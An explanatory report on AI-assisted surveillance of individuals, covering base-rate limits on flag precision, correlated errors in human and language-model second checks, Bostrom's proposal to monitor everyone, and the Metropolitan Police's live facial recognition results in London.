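# AI monitoring and enforcement against individuals and small groups

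## What enforcement against individuals involves, and the arithmetic of rare offenders

Fine-grained enforcement means enforcing a rule against one person or one act at a time, such as a single message, payment or minute of video. Most controls on dangerous activity work on larger units. Treaties bind states, inspectors visit factories, and regulators fine companies. These methods can miss a small actor, meaning an individual, a handful of people or a small organisation without state backing. Punishment comes too late to prevent a massacre or an epidemic, so the aim is often preventive policing, which stops a person before the harmful act. The most sweeping version is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone. Narrower versions already operate at airports, on streets and inside messaging services.

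Human labour used to limit how many people could be monitored. Police could tap a telephone, but an officer then had to listen. In *The Internet Enabled Mass Surveillance. AI Will Enable Mass Spying* (Schneier on Security, 2023), security specialist Bruce Schneier distinguished surveillance, which records where people go and whom they talk to, from spying, which captures what they say. Phones and payment cards had already made surveillance cheap, but spying stayed expensive because somebody had to make sense of each conversation. Schneier expected language models to remove that expense, since they can sort millions of conversations by topic.

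The journalist James Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, gives two examples of how surveillance used to be limited by the capacity to analyse what it collected. London has cameras everywhere, but nobody watches what they record. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected far more than it could analyse, and after spending billions of dollars it could point to one success, detecting an $8,500 donation to the Somali group al-Shabab. Ball argues that only policy and budgets now prevent pervasive surveillance, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the labour it needs. That may be right about reading and watching, but picking out the few dangerous people is harder, and reducing the labour of analysis solves only part of that problem.

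### Five steps

Any system that enforces rules against individuals has to collect data, link the data to a person, assess the data, act on the assessment, and correct its own errors and abuses. Air passenger screening in the European Union involves all five steps. According to *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (Wernick, Söderholm and Medlar, 2025), airlines send 19 categories of data, including names and payment details, to an office in each member state. Names and identity documents link each record to a traveller. Software compares the record with police databases or with preset criteria for suspicious travel. A staff member reviews every hit before it can go to police, customs or border guards. Correction is the weak point, because Finnish law keeps the software's workings secret and national security can override a passenger's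 right to see the data, so someone wrongly flagged may never learn why.

Failure at one step undoes the others. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and receiver can read a message, so the service carrying it cannot judge what it says. When someone uses a borrowed phone, an accurate record of what they did is attached to the wrong person. A correct flag prevents nothing if no officer follows it up in time. Where correction fails, the same innocent people continue to be harmed, or the operators use the system against their critics without anyone outside finding out.

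### Three kinds of judgement

The easiest judgement is whether someone is a known person, for instance whether a face matches one on a watchlist of people the authorities already seek. The question has a definite answer, which an identity check can often provide on the spot. According to *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, testers frequently set commercial face recognition to allow one false match per million comparisons. That rate applies to each comparison, so if a system compares a passer-by with 10,000 faces, the chance of a false match is about one in a hundred.

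Detecting a defined act, such as finding a copy of an illegal photograph or a car in a closed street, is a different task. A rule defines what counts, so a reviewer can look at the record and decide. Context can still make the decision hard, because a joke and a threat can use the same words.

Predicting an intention is harder than either, because no act has yet happened to check the prediction against. Suicide and self-harm differ from violence against others, but research on them shows how well software can predict a rare, deliberate act. *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm* (Spittal, Guo and colleagues, 2025) pooled 53 studies with 35 million records and 249,000 cases. The algorithms caught 45 to 82 per cent of cases and wrongly flagged 5 to 9 per cent of everyone else. About one person in 10,000 in the general population dies by suicide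 each year, so even with a slightly better tool, only about one flag in a thousand would be correct. Software for predicting attacks would also have less data to learn from, because no police force has records of 249,000 past attackers.

A single system can combine these tasks. EU passenger screening matches names against databases and also applies criteria to travellers nobody was looking for. The accuracy of the matching is very little evidence of how accurate the criteria are.

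### Precision when offenders are rare

Three quantities decide how far anyone can trust a flag. The base rate, p, is the share of the monitored population that really is what the system looks for. Sensitivity, s, is the share of real offenders that the system flags. The false positive rate, f, is the share of innocent people that it flags. Together they give the precision, the share of flags that are correct, through Bayes' rule, which Pollanen (2025), in *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure*, applies to surveillance:

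precision = s·p / (s·p + f·(1 − p))

The numerator is the share of the population that the system flags rightly. The denominator adds the share that it flags wrongly.

In a country of 300 million people where one person in a million is dangerous, there are 300 dangerous people. A system with a sensitivity of 99 per cent and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, far better than any of the suicide tools, would find 297 of them. It would also flag about 300,000 innocent people, so only about one flag in a thousand would be right. The base rate is an assumption, but a familiar one. Schneier on Security's *Criminal Intent Prescreening and the Base Rate Fallacy* uses the same figure to criticise a US airport programme, and its *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy* applies the same reasoning to the NSA.

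Better sensitivity hardly helps. A system that missed nobody would find three more people and leave the 300,000 where they were. The false positive rate does the work:

| False positive rate | Innocent people the system flags | Correct flags, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 300,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 0.001% | 3,000 | 1 in 11 |
| 0.0001% (one in a million) | 300 | 1 in 2 |

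Half of a system's flags will be right only when its false positive rate is about equal to the base rate, the share of people who are dangerous. If the original system is used on a group in which one person in a thousand is dangerous, half its flags will be right without any improvement in the software.

The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), an official American review, illustrates this point with two imaginary groups of 10,000 people and a lie detector better than any real one. In a group of criminal suspects, half of them guilty, 83 to 98 per cent of those who fail the test are guilty, depending on the threshold for failing. In a group of security agency employees that includes ten spies, only 0.5 to 5 per cent of those who fail are spies. With a threshold strict enough to catch eight of the ten spies, the test also implicates about 1,600 loyal employees.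 A more lenient threshold implicates fewer loyal employees but misses more spies. The Council found that the base rate, the share of people tested who are guilty, matters far more than the test's accuracy or the threshold.

Police can therefore gain a great deal by first narrowing the group they monitor, using a tip-off or a suspicious purchase. But this leaves unwatched all those outside the group, who may include the small actors with no record whom mass monitoring is supposed to find.

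Pollanen gives a reason to doubt that more data about each person would narrow the search. Suppose a system tracks 1,000 indicators, such as places visited or payments made, and an innocent person has a 0.5 per cent chance of matching each one. The odds of matching 15 indicators chosen in advance are about one in 30 decillion, but a system that flags anyone with any 15 matches will flag about 226 innocent people in a city of a million. Adding indicators without raising the threshold flags more innocent people. In Pollanen's example of a border system with 100 indicators, a threshold of five matches and 50 per cent more indicators each year, the average innocent traveller reaches the threshold after about four years. DNA matching avoids this problem because its chance of a false match is around one in a trillion, so a search of a million profiles should almost never produce one. Pollanen's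 model counts every match equally and has not been tested on operational data. A system that gave stronger evidence more weight could do better, but it would still need error rates closer to those of DNA matching than to those of behavioural prediction.

How much harm 300,000 false flags do depends on what follows a flag. Scientific American's *The paradoxical math of false alarms* points out that most fire alarms are false too. People put up with them because each one does little harm. If a reviewer needs an hour per flag, checking the flags from one pass over the whole country would occupy about 170 staff for a year, which is a small effort for finding 297 potential mass murderers. If each flag leads to a home search or a night in a cell, the same error rate does far more harm.

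The public may tolerate more false positives than critics expect. Wernick and colleagues note that EU passenger screening, at an assumed accuracy of 99.9 per cent, would wrongly flag about 500,000 travellers a year. Yet the 1,550 Finnish adults they surveyed accepted a false positive rate of 14.7 per cent for air travel. Finns trust their police unusually highly, so the result may not hold elsewhere, and the researchers also wonder whether people can properly weigh a harm that falls on somebody else.

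### A second check

EU law does not address the base rate problem directly. It relies on human review, in which a person checks a machine's flag before anything happens to the person flagged. In theory, this works very well. If a second check, with the same error rates as the first and fully independent of it, examined everyone the first system flagged, it would still flag 294 of the 297 dangerous people but only about 300 of the 300,000 innocent ones. The chance that a flagged person is dangerous would rise from about 1 in 1,000 after one check to about even after two.

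Everything hangs on the word "independent". Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often two checkers make the same mistake. When both have the false positive rate f, and r is the correlation between their errors, it becomes:

share of innocent people whom both flag = f² + r·f·(1 − f)

When r is zero, the result is one in a million. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 language models judge true and false statements and found a correlation of about 0.25 between their errors. With r at 0.25, both checks flag about 75,000 innocent people, and about one flag in 250 is correct. The second check clears three of every four people the first wrongly flagged, whereas an independent check would clear 999 in 1,000. The models in that experiment erred far more often than 0.1 per cent of the time, so the figure of 75,000 illustrates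 the scale and is not a forecast.

Buying the second check from another company helps less than one might hope, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on one set of exam questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3 per cent on legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

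Human reviewers tend to make mistakes on the same cases as face recognition systems, because a good system's false matches are mostly lookalikes, which also fool people. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) asked people to review lists of candidates from a passport system. The reviewers erred more than half the time on adult faces, and trained passport officers did no better than students. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) gave 129 people advice from a system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time. The advice improved their accuracy, but not to the level of the system alone, and it lowered their accuracy when the system was wrong.

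Reviewers also tend to miss more offenders when offenders are rare. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier experiment in which people missed a quarter of mismatched faces when mismatches made up half the pairs, and nearly half of them when mismatches made up only a tenth. A reviewer who has rightly dismissed 999 flags may well dismiss the thousandth even if it is correct. A second check helps much more if it brings in different evidence, such as a fingerprint or an interview, than if it is another look at the same picture.

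### Repeated testing

The calculation so far covers a single pass, but monitoring goes on every day. If an innocent person has a chance f of being falsely flagged each day, and errors on different days are independent, the chance of at least one flag in n days is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. At 0.1 per cent a day, that is about 31 per cent in a year, or some 92 million people in the country of 300 million. Reviewing each day's flags at an hour per flag would take 37,500 people working every day of the year, instead of the 170 reviewers needed for a single pass. Even a daily rate of one in a million would flag about 110,000 innocent people in a year.

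Breast cancer screening shows that errors can accumulate this way in practice. *Cumulative Probability of False-Positive Results After 10 Years of Screening* (Ho, Bissell and colleagues, 2022) used data on about 900,000 women and found that 8.2 per cent of annual digital mammograms led to a false recall. It estimated that 56.3 per cent of women screened annually for ten years would have at least one false recall, close to the 57.5 per cent expected if errors were fully independent. With screening every second year, the estimate fell to 38.1 per cent.

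Surveillance errors may well repeat more than that. If the same habit or the same neighbour triggers the system every morning, far fewer than 92 million people are ever flagged, but those people are flagged repeatedly. Some people will also be more likely to be flagged than others. Pollanen gives an example of two neighbourhoods of 100,000 innocent people each, where closer surveillance makes a chance match four times as likely in one as in the other. The lightly watched neighbourhood produces 1,400 false alerts and the heavily watched one 32,300. An operator could exempt people whom a reviewer has already cleared, but that would also exempt any dangerous person who had once passed review.

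An error rate alone is therefore not enough to judge a real system. An outsider also needs to know whom the system monitors and how often, which of the three judgements it makes, who acts on a flag, and who oversees the monitoring.

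## Bostrom's proposal to monitor everyone

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far the balls have been white, for beneficial inventions, or shades of grey, for moderately harmful or mixed ones. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one by luck. He leaves open whether the urn contains any, but argues that if it does, governments may need to be able to watch everyone all the time.

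Bostrom claims only to have found a reason for stronger surveillance and gives no overall verdict on it, although critics sometimes read his proposal as a plan. He says the strength of that reason depends on how likely a black ball is. He writes almost nothing about the downsides of surveillance, partly because they are already well known, and he warns readers not to infer that he thinks they are minor.

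### From easy weapons to preventive policing

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are so hard to produce that only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a sheet of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough. Any inventive science student could then have destroyed a city. He expects that hundreds of people would have done so, out of hatred, revenge, greed, delusion or curiosity, without needing to work together.

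Bostrom calls a technology a Type-1 vulnerability if it is so destructive and so easy to use that a few ill-disposed people make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world GDP that lasts over a decade. If a weapon is easier to use, less destructive uses can add up to devastation. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. But if they could spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success would be enough to devastate civilisation.

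Bostrom calls the people who would do such things, even at high cost to themselves, the "apocalyptic residual". He finds it plausible that they make up more than one person in a million, or more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. His main argument is that human character varies so much that some small fraction of people would choose any given act, however cruel or self-defeating. He also points out that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons.

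Bostrom thinks several gentler remedies would not work as general solutions. Giving up technological research would mean halting invention nearly everywhere, which would itself be a catastrophe. He favours slowing the most dangerous lines of research and speeding up protective ones, but this may only buy time. Censorship fails because somebody else will rediscover the secret. Restricting materials works for a rare one like plutonium but would not work for one as common as glass. The threat of punishment does not deter people who are willing to die.

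Bostrom estimates that changing people's motives enough to halve the "apocalyptic residual", the group willing to devastate civilisation, would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. Nobody knows how many such people it would take to do so with a future technology. It might be one, a hundred or ten thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as about equally likely. Halving the group reduces it by 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the uncertainty covers three to six orders of magnitude, the chance that this reduction prevents the devastation is therefore 5 to 10 per cent.

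The remaining option is preventive policing, which would require states to monitor their citizens closely enough to "intercept anybody who begins preparing an act of mass destruction". Bostrom pairs this with a global authority strong enough to make every state take part, because a single country that refused could provide a base for an attack that kills billions elsewhere.

### The High-tech Panopticon

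Bostrom illustrates such policing with a "High-tech Panopticon", named after the prison design in which one guard could watch every inmate. Everyone wears a device around the neck with the deliberately Orwellian name "freedom tag". It has microphones and cameras pointing in several directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted sound and video. Software classifies the wearer's activities, hand movements and nearby objects as the recording arrives.

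When the software finds something suspicious, it sends the recording to a monitoring station, a large office complex staffed day and night, where an officer watches and listens to it. The officer can speak to the wearer, ask for an explanation or a better view, and send an inspector, a police unit or a drone. If the wearer carries on after repeated warnings, the police may arrest the wearer. People may take the tag off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most indoor spaces and vehicles.

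A worn tag works in two situations where narrower systems fail. It stays with one person, so it shows who did what even when that person borrows somebody else's phone. Its camera can also film the screen and keyboard, so it can capture messages that are end-to-end encrypted.

The software blurs intimate parts of the body to protect privacy. It can also hide faces and name tags until investigators need them. Both software and people check on the officers. In one variant, a hundred randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized version of each suspicious recording, and the authorities receive the recording only if at least ten vote to investigate further. Another variant puts tags only on people the authorities already consider a heightened concern, which would leave out anyone with no record.

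### Price and staff

Bostrom suggests that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, it could cover the whole world for less than 1 per cent of world GDP. He assumes the $140 figure and doesn't break it down. It works out to 1.6 cents per hour of recording, which would have to pay for the device, transmission, storage, analysis and staff.

The percentage was right in 2019 only if GDP was measured at purchasing power parity, which allows for lower prices in poorer countries. The world had about 7.7 billion people, so at $140 per person the bill would have been $1.08 trillion. That was 0.8 per cent of world GDP at purchasing power parity (roughly $135 trillion), but 1.2 per cent at market exchange rates (roughly $88 trillion). By 2025 world GDP had reached about $117 trillion at market rates, and $140 each for 8.2 billion people came to just under 1 per cent of that. Market rates are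 the better test for cameras and chips, which cost much the same everywhere. In a country that produces $1,000 per person per year, a system costing $140 per person would take 14 per cent of national output.

The number of staff needed depends almost entirely on how many false alarms there are. Suppose one tag in a thousand raises an alert each day and an officer spends ten minutes on each alert. With 8 billion tags, that is 8 million alerts and 1.33 million hours of work a day, or about 170,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. To cover weekends and holidays, the stations would have to employ about 280,000. At $50,000 a year each, these officers would cost less than $2 a year per person watched.

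But one alert per thousand tags is a demanding standard. A tag records 1,440 minutes a day, so if the software judges each minute separately, it can make only one false alarm in 1.44 million minutes. That is close to the one-in-a-million setting that testers use for face recognition, which has the much easier job of comparing two faces. Software that made more mistakes would soon need an impossible number of officers:

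| False alarms per minute of recording | Alerts a day | Officers at work each day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1.44 million | 8 million | 170,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 115 million | 2.4 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.15 billion | 24 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11.5 billion | 240 million |

The citizen jury would be harder to staff. Even at the lowest rate in the table, it would need 800 million people a day, a tenth of the world's population.

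Officers would also have trouble staying attentive. If the 8,000 people in the apocalyptic residual each triggered the system once a year, one alert in 365,000 would be genuine. An officer who handled 48 alerts per shift would see a real plotter about once every 35 years. Real plotters would be far rarer than the mismatched faces that reviewers tended to miss in experiments. Managers could plant staged alerts to keep officers attentive, but this would require more staff.

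Each ordinary crime the system looked for would bring the officers more alerts. Bostrom thinks the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime and reducing spending on courts and prisons. But his argument supports only the power to suppress acts that a very large majority strongly condemns. A system that has to catch thieves and drug dealers to cover its costs has a much broader purpose.

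### Whether it could stop an attack

Bostrom says the feasibility of intercepting an act depends on how long the act takes, how observable it is, and whether the authorities can tell it apart from behaviour they want to permit.

Someone who can't be deterred will ignore a voice from the tag, so a person or machine has to reach them quickly. Police drones show roughly how fast this can be done now. In 2018, Chula Vista in California started the first American programme that sends drones to emergency calls, and the Chula Vista Police Department (2026) counted its 25,000th mission in May 2026. An officer listens to calls live and can launch a drone straight away. On the 17,170 calls where the drone arrived first, it took 97 seconds on average, according to DroneXL (2026). Leaving out the calls where it arrived second makes the drone look slightly faster. Earlier figures from the department are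 93 seconds for calls where the drone arrived before officers and 110 seconds overall.

Government Technology reports a slower average of about three and a half minutes for the most urgent calls in 2024, compared with nearly eight for patrol cars. This average is probably slower because of when timing starts, since the flight is only part of the time between a call and an arrival.

The best evidence comes from Montgomery County, Maryland, where the criminologist Scott Mourtgos ran the first randomised trial of such drones between December 2025 and April 2026. The University of South Carolina's *Early research on drones used as first responders reveals potential* reports that drones made 652 flights and took a median of 4.6 minutes from call to arrival, while patrols took 12.3 minutes. When the police sent both, the drone arrived first nearly three times in four.

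These programmes cover small areas. Brookhaven, Georgia, has two launch sites for about 12 square miles, and its drones arrive in 70 seconds on average, according to *Drone as First Responder*, a guide from CJTTEC, an American centre that evaluates police technology. In a trial in the town of Gilbert, each dock served a radius of three miles, or about 28 square miles (DroneXL, 2026). At that range, covering the land area of the United States would take at least 125,000 docks, before allowing for overlap or for bad weather that grounds the drones.

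A drone that arrives in time can film, shine a light and perhaps speak, but today an officer has to make the arrest. Police took an average of 146 minutes to respond in New Orleans in 2023, and 33 minutes in New York, according to CJTTEC. Those averages presumably include many minor calls. Even at Montgomery County's speeds, if reviewing an alert took ten minutes, a drone would arrive about 15 minutes after the alert and a patrol about 22 minutes after it. Officers could act on the most alarming recordings sooner.

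Whether a 15-minute response is fast enough depends on the weapon. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, a five-person team works for a year, which would give the police plenty of time. In another, somebody builds a nuclear weapon at the kitchen sink in an afternoon, and a drone or a patrol might arrive in time if the software raised the alarm early. If the last step is connecting a battery or opening a vial, nobody will arrive in time, so the system has to recognise the preparations.

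A camera worn on the chest would clearly show someone arranging glass, metal and a battery in a forbidden pattern. It might show very little of use in biology, because moving clear liquid between tubes looks the same whether the liquid is harmless or deadly. The authorities would need to know what was in the tubes and whether the work had approval, which a camera cannot show.

Telling the act apart from permitted behaviour is harder when the weapon is new. Software can look for a known recipe only if the people who build and test the software know roughly what the recipe is, and Bostrom expects such secrets to leak. If nobody in government has discovered the recipe yet, the software has no examples to learn from and can only flag behaviour that seems odd. It would then be predicting intentions, which is error-prone when plotters are rare.

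Bostrom thinks a state that made full use of existing technology could protect itself against "a considerable chunk" of Type-1 vulnerabilities. This is plausible for attacks whose preparation is slow, visible and distinctive, but he offers no evidence that it holds for others. He argues that gentler remedies are not general solutions, and surveillance is not one either by the same standard.

### Will and skill

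Few people both want to destroy civilisation and are able to. If 8,000 people have the will, one person in 10,000 has the skill, and the two are unrelated, the expected number with both is 0.8. If a new technique makes the necessary weapon easy enough for one person in ten to build, the number rises to 800. Will and skill could also be linked, since the delusions or despair that drive some people to violence may make it harder for them to finish a long technical project.

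Bostrom answers that a black ball is easy to use by definition. This is fair, but the objection still bears on whether such technologies exist and how soon they might arrive. While the skill remains scarce, the police can watch a much smaller group. Bostrom notes that at first only specialists in certain laboratories may be able to use a dangerous technique, and that screening them could reduce the risk for several years.

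### The risk of permanent tyranny

Bostrom's system has to make it virtually impossible for any small group to carry out a serious crime. Under a tyrant, organising an opposition is a serious crime, so the cameras and officers used to stop the release of a pathogen would also stop a plot to restore elections. Bostrom wants the power reserved for acts that nearly everyone condemns, but the people in charge could change that rule. With a world government, there would also be no free country left to flee to or learn from. He accepts that if a harmful ideology captured such a government, "it could be game over for political progress".

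Bostrom argues that waiting until a black ball appears before building a worldwide monitoring system could be too late. A laboratory might publish a result, and a blogger might explain the following week how anyone can kill with it, leaving hours or days to respond. The monitoring system would take many years to build. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving most of it switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it carries a risk even if nobody intends to switch on the rest.

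Bostrom suggests reducing that risk by requiring several independent parties to approve each use and by showing officials only the information they need. He also argues that building a careful system in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built in a panic. It might, but a panicked government could also seize the careful system and remove its safeguards. Bostrom concedes in a note that even an uncorrupted system might inspire others to build versions without democratic controls.

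Suppose permanent tyranny would be as bad as the devastation the system is meant to prevent. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a Type-1 black ball and the system would stop half of the resulting disasters, it lowers the risk of devastation by 5 percentage points. It is then worth building only if it raises the chance of permanent tyranny by less than 5 points. This calculation leaves out the everyday harm of being watched, which Bostrom thinks could make people more guarded and conventional. Nobody has a reliable estimate of any of these probabilities, and anyone who thinks the system is more likely to cause tyranny than to prevent devastation can accept his whole argument and still reject the system.

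### Radicalisation and defence

Surveillance might also create some of the people it is supposed to catch. Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, proposes that totalitarianism radicalises a significant part of the apocalyptic residual. He names the effect after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, an astrophysicist who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. Ćirković warns that expanded surveillance could radicalise people even if the government means well. His evidence is the novel and earlier writing on totalitarianism, so the size of the effect is unknown.

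If, as Bostrom estimates, halving the apocalyptic residual lowers the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, doubling it should raise the risk by a similarly modest amount. A system that stopped nearly every attack would more than make up for that. This argument is weaker for the years it takes to build the system, when people would already resent it but it would not yet protect them.

Ćirković offers his ideas as additions to Bostrom's policies. He wants governments to reduce the threat of totalitarianism, and researchers to map how technologies depend on one another so that they can spot black-ball technologies before anyone invents them. Such a map would help most with weapons that come from well-understood fields, though it might also show attackers where to look.

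Better defences could make some weapons harmless without the need to monitor anyone. Cheap vaccines and good masks would protect people from a pathogen whether it came from a terrorist, a laboratory accident or a bat. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that whether a pathogen can cause a pandemic depends partly on the immune systems it encounters. Whether a technology is a black ball therefore depends on which other technologies already exist.

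Bostrom agrees that protective technology deserves priority. He worries about a weapon that has no adequate defence, or whose defence arrives decades late. A defence such as a vaccine has to reach billions of people to stop an attacker who needs to succeed only once. By his definition, a technology that ordinary defences can handle does not create a Type-1 vulnerability. This definition protects his argument but leaves open how many real technologies the argument covers.

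Nielsen takes the possibility of such weapons seriously but is very hesitant about Bostrom's remedy. He suspects there are other solutions, though he does not yet know which is the most promising. He also asks whether a surveillance system could suppress catastrophic risks while guaranteeing liberties at least as good as today's, which he calls "provably beneficial surveillance". He is encouraged that past systems mostly served the governments that ran them and had little outside oversight, because this means obvious improvements remain untried. Bostrom thinks it might be prudent to start with narrower measures, such as background checks in certain laboratories and closer tracking of biological materials and equipment. He expects these to protect against only some black balls, and perhaps only for a while.

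## Live facial recognition in London

London's main police force, the Metropolitan Police (the Met), scans more than three million faces a year in public places and compares each with a watchlist. Unlike Bostrom's system, the software only has to recognise people the police have already named. The Met began testing live facial recognition in 2016 and has used it routinely since January 2020.

### From a face to an arrest

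*R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court judgment on the Met's policy, describes how the system works. Before a deployment, officers compile a watchlist from existing photographs. Software turns each photograph into a template, a set of numbers that represents the features of the face. Cameras, usually on a marked van, then film everyone who walks through a small area. The software detects each face, makes a template of it and compares that template with every one on the watchlist. Each comparison produces a similarity score, and the software alerts nearby officers if the score is above a set threshold.

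A trained officer looks at the two pictures and decides whether the match is plausible and whether to approach the person. Under Met policy, an alert alone does not justify an arrest, search or detention, so the officer has to make further checks. If there is no alert, the system deletes the template immediately and blurs the face on the officers' screens. The Met normally deletes the footage within 31 days and the watchlist within 24 hours.

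At a higher threshold, the software flags fewer innocent people but misses more wanted ones. The Met used 0.6 until June 2024 and has used 0.64 since late July that year. These are points on the software's own scale, so 0.64 does not mean a 64 per cent chance that a match is right.

### Two error rates

Between September 2024 and September 2025 the Metropolitan Police carried out 203 deployments and scanned 3,147,436 faces. The system raised 2,077 alerts, of which the Met counted 10 as false. The force's *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports 962 arrests and a false alert rate of 0.0003 per cent of faces scanned.

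That rate is the share of all scanned faces that led to a false alert, about one in 315,000. The share of alerts that were false is 0.48 per cent, or one in 208. The first figure is about 1,500 times smaller because it also counts the three million faces that never set off an alert. It measures the risk to a passer-by, but an officer deciding how far to trust an alert needs the second figure. By either measure the system is far more precise than any tool for predicting behaviour.

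The software also had a lower false match rate on the street than in the laboratory. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, a British government institute, tested it at a threshold of 0.6. The software wrongly matched one passer-by in 6,000 with 10,000 people on the watchlist, and one in 60,000 with 1,000 people. Both results equal about one false match per 60 million comparisons. The Met's watchlists averaged 15,537 people between September 2024 and May 2025, so at the laboratory's rate the software would have produced about 800 false alerts in a year instead of the actual 10.

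The higher threshold probably explains much of the difference. But even from January to early September 2024, when it mostly used the old threshold, the Met recorded one false alert per 33,435 faces, a rate several times lower than the laboratory's. Some false matches may also be missing from the Met's count, since nobody can check an alert if the person disappears into the crowd.

Only 46 per cent of correct alerts that year led to an arrest, partly because the watchlist includes people who are free but subject to court orders. In July 2025 the cameras in Lewisham picked out a registered sex offender whose order banned software that hides browsing history. Officers found such an app on his phone, and he went to prison. According to Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge*, the courts were seeking 549 of the people arrested that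 year and the Met was seeking 347.

More recent figures are similar. South West Londoner's *Live facial recognition* reports more than 3.5 million faces scanned and 1,010 arrests in the calendar year 2025, and the Metropolitan Police's *Met wins judicial review over use of Live Facial Recognition* reports 12 false alerts for that year.

### A false alert on the street

None of the 10 false alerts in the Met's annual report led to an arrest. Officers spoke to six of the misidentified people for less than five minutes each and did not stop the other four.

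In February 2024, officers stopped Shaun Thompson, a volunteer who works with young people at risk of violence, near London Bridge. The system had matched him with his brother, whom a court wanted for breach of bail. Officers doubted the match but still questioned him and made him prove his identity. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. A photo of his passport on his phone helped establish who he was. South West Londoner reports that they held him for 30 minutes.

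Because Thompson resembles his brother, officers could not clear him by looking at the pictures again, but they could by checking his passport. The system could flag him again for the same reason whenever his brother is on the list, so his risk of being wrongly flagged is far higher than one in 315,000.

### Croydon and the railway stations

From October 2025 to March 2026, the Met tested cameras fixed to lampposts and buildings in Croydon. Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot* reports 470,000 faces scanned over 24 operations, with 173 arrests and one false alert. The British Transport Police ran a separate pilot at busy London stations. By June 2026 it had scanned over 330,000 faces without a correct alert, according to a post by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London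 stations* (2026). *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) gives later figures of more than 500,000 faces scanned and £320,000 spent, still with one false match and no arrests.

| Deployment | Faces | False alerts | Faces per false alert | Arrests | Faces per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Met, September 2024 to September 2025 | 3,147,436 | 10 | 315,000 | 962 | 3,300 |
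| Croydon pilot | 470,000 | 1 | 470,000 | 173 | 2,700 |
| Railway stations pilot | 500,000 | 1 | 500,000 | 0 | none |

The two pilots had almost the same false alert rate per face, but each had only one false alert, which is too few to show which was more accurate. In Croydon more than 99 per cent of alerts were correct, while at the stations none were. The base rate is the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist. If it is zero, every alert is false, however accurate the software is.

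At Croydon's rate, scanning half a million faces would have led to about 184 arrests, so bad luck cannot explain the lack of correct alerts at the stations. The Met chose Croydon for its high crime, and more than 60 per cent of those arrested had committed their offences there, whereas commuters at a large station come from many areas. The railway police may also have used a shorter or less suitable watchlist, or their cameras may have missed people who were on it. It is impossible to tell from the lack of correct alerts alone which of these explanations is right.

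### Missed people and the fall in crime

The police cannot count how many wanted people the cameras missed, because the system deletes the template of anyone it fails to recognise. Measuring this requires a test in which somebody already knows who is passing. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the software recognised about 89 per cent of the people on the watchlist at a threshold of 0.6. If it did as well on the street, it would have missed somebody on the watchlist about 250 times, based on the 2,067 correct alerts in the Met's annual figures. The real number is probably higher, since the Met now uses a stricter threshold. The Met also normally announces deployments in advance and puts up signs, so wanted people can avoid the cameras.

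Most people on the watchlist never come near the cameras. A statistician at Britain's Equality and Human Rights Commission examined 130 deployments and found that the average one identified 0.06 per cent of its list, or about nine people out of 15,537. The highest share in any deployment was 0.16 per cent.

The Met also credits the cameras with reducing crime. Its *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* says that crime in the Croydon area fell by 10.5 per cent compared with the same months a year earlier, and that offences classed as violence against women and girls fell by 21 per cent. Without a comparison to a similar area that had no cameras, these figures cannot separate the cameras' effect from a wider fall in crime. An area chosen for its high crime may also improve without any help, because an unusually bad year tends to be followed by a more ordinary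 one.

The police made 173 arrests, one for every 35 minutes the cameras were running, so the cameras ran for only about 100 hours, or 2 per cent of the six months. Those arrests might still reduce crime, especially if some of the people arrested were prolific offenders. To find out, the police could choose several similar areas, put cameras in half of them at random and compare crime levels.

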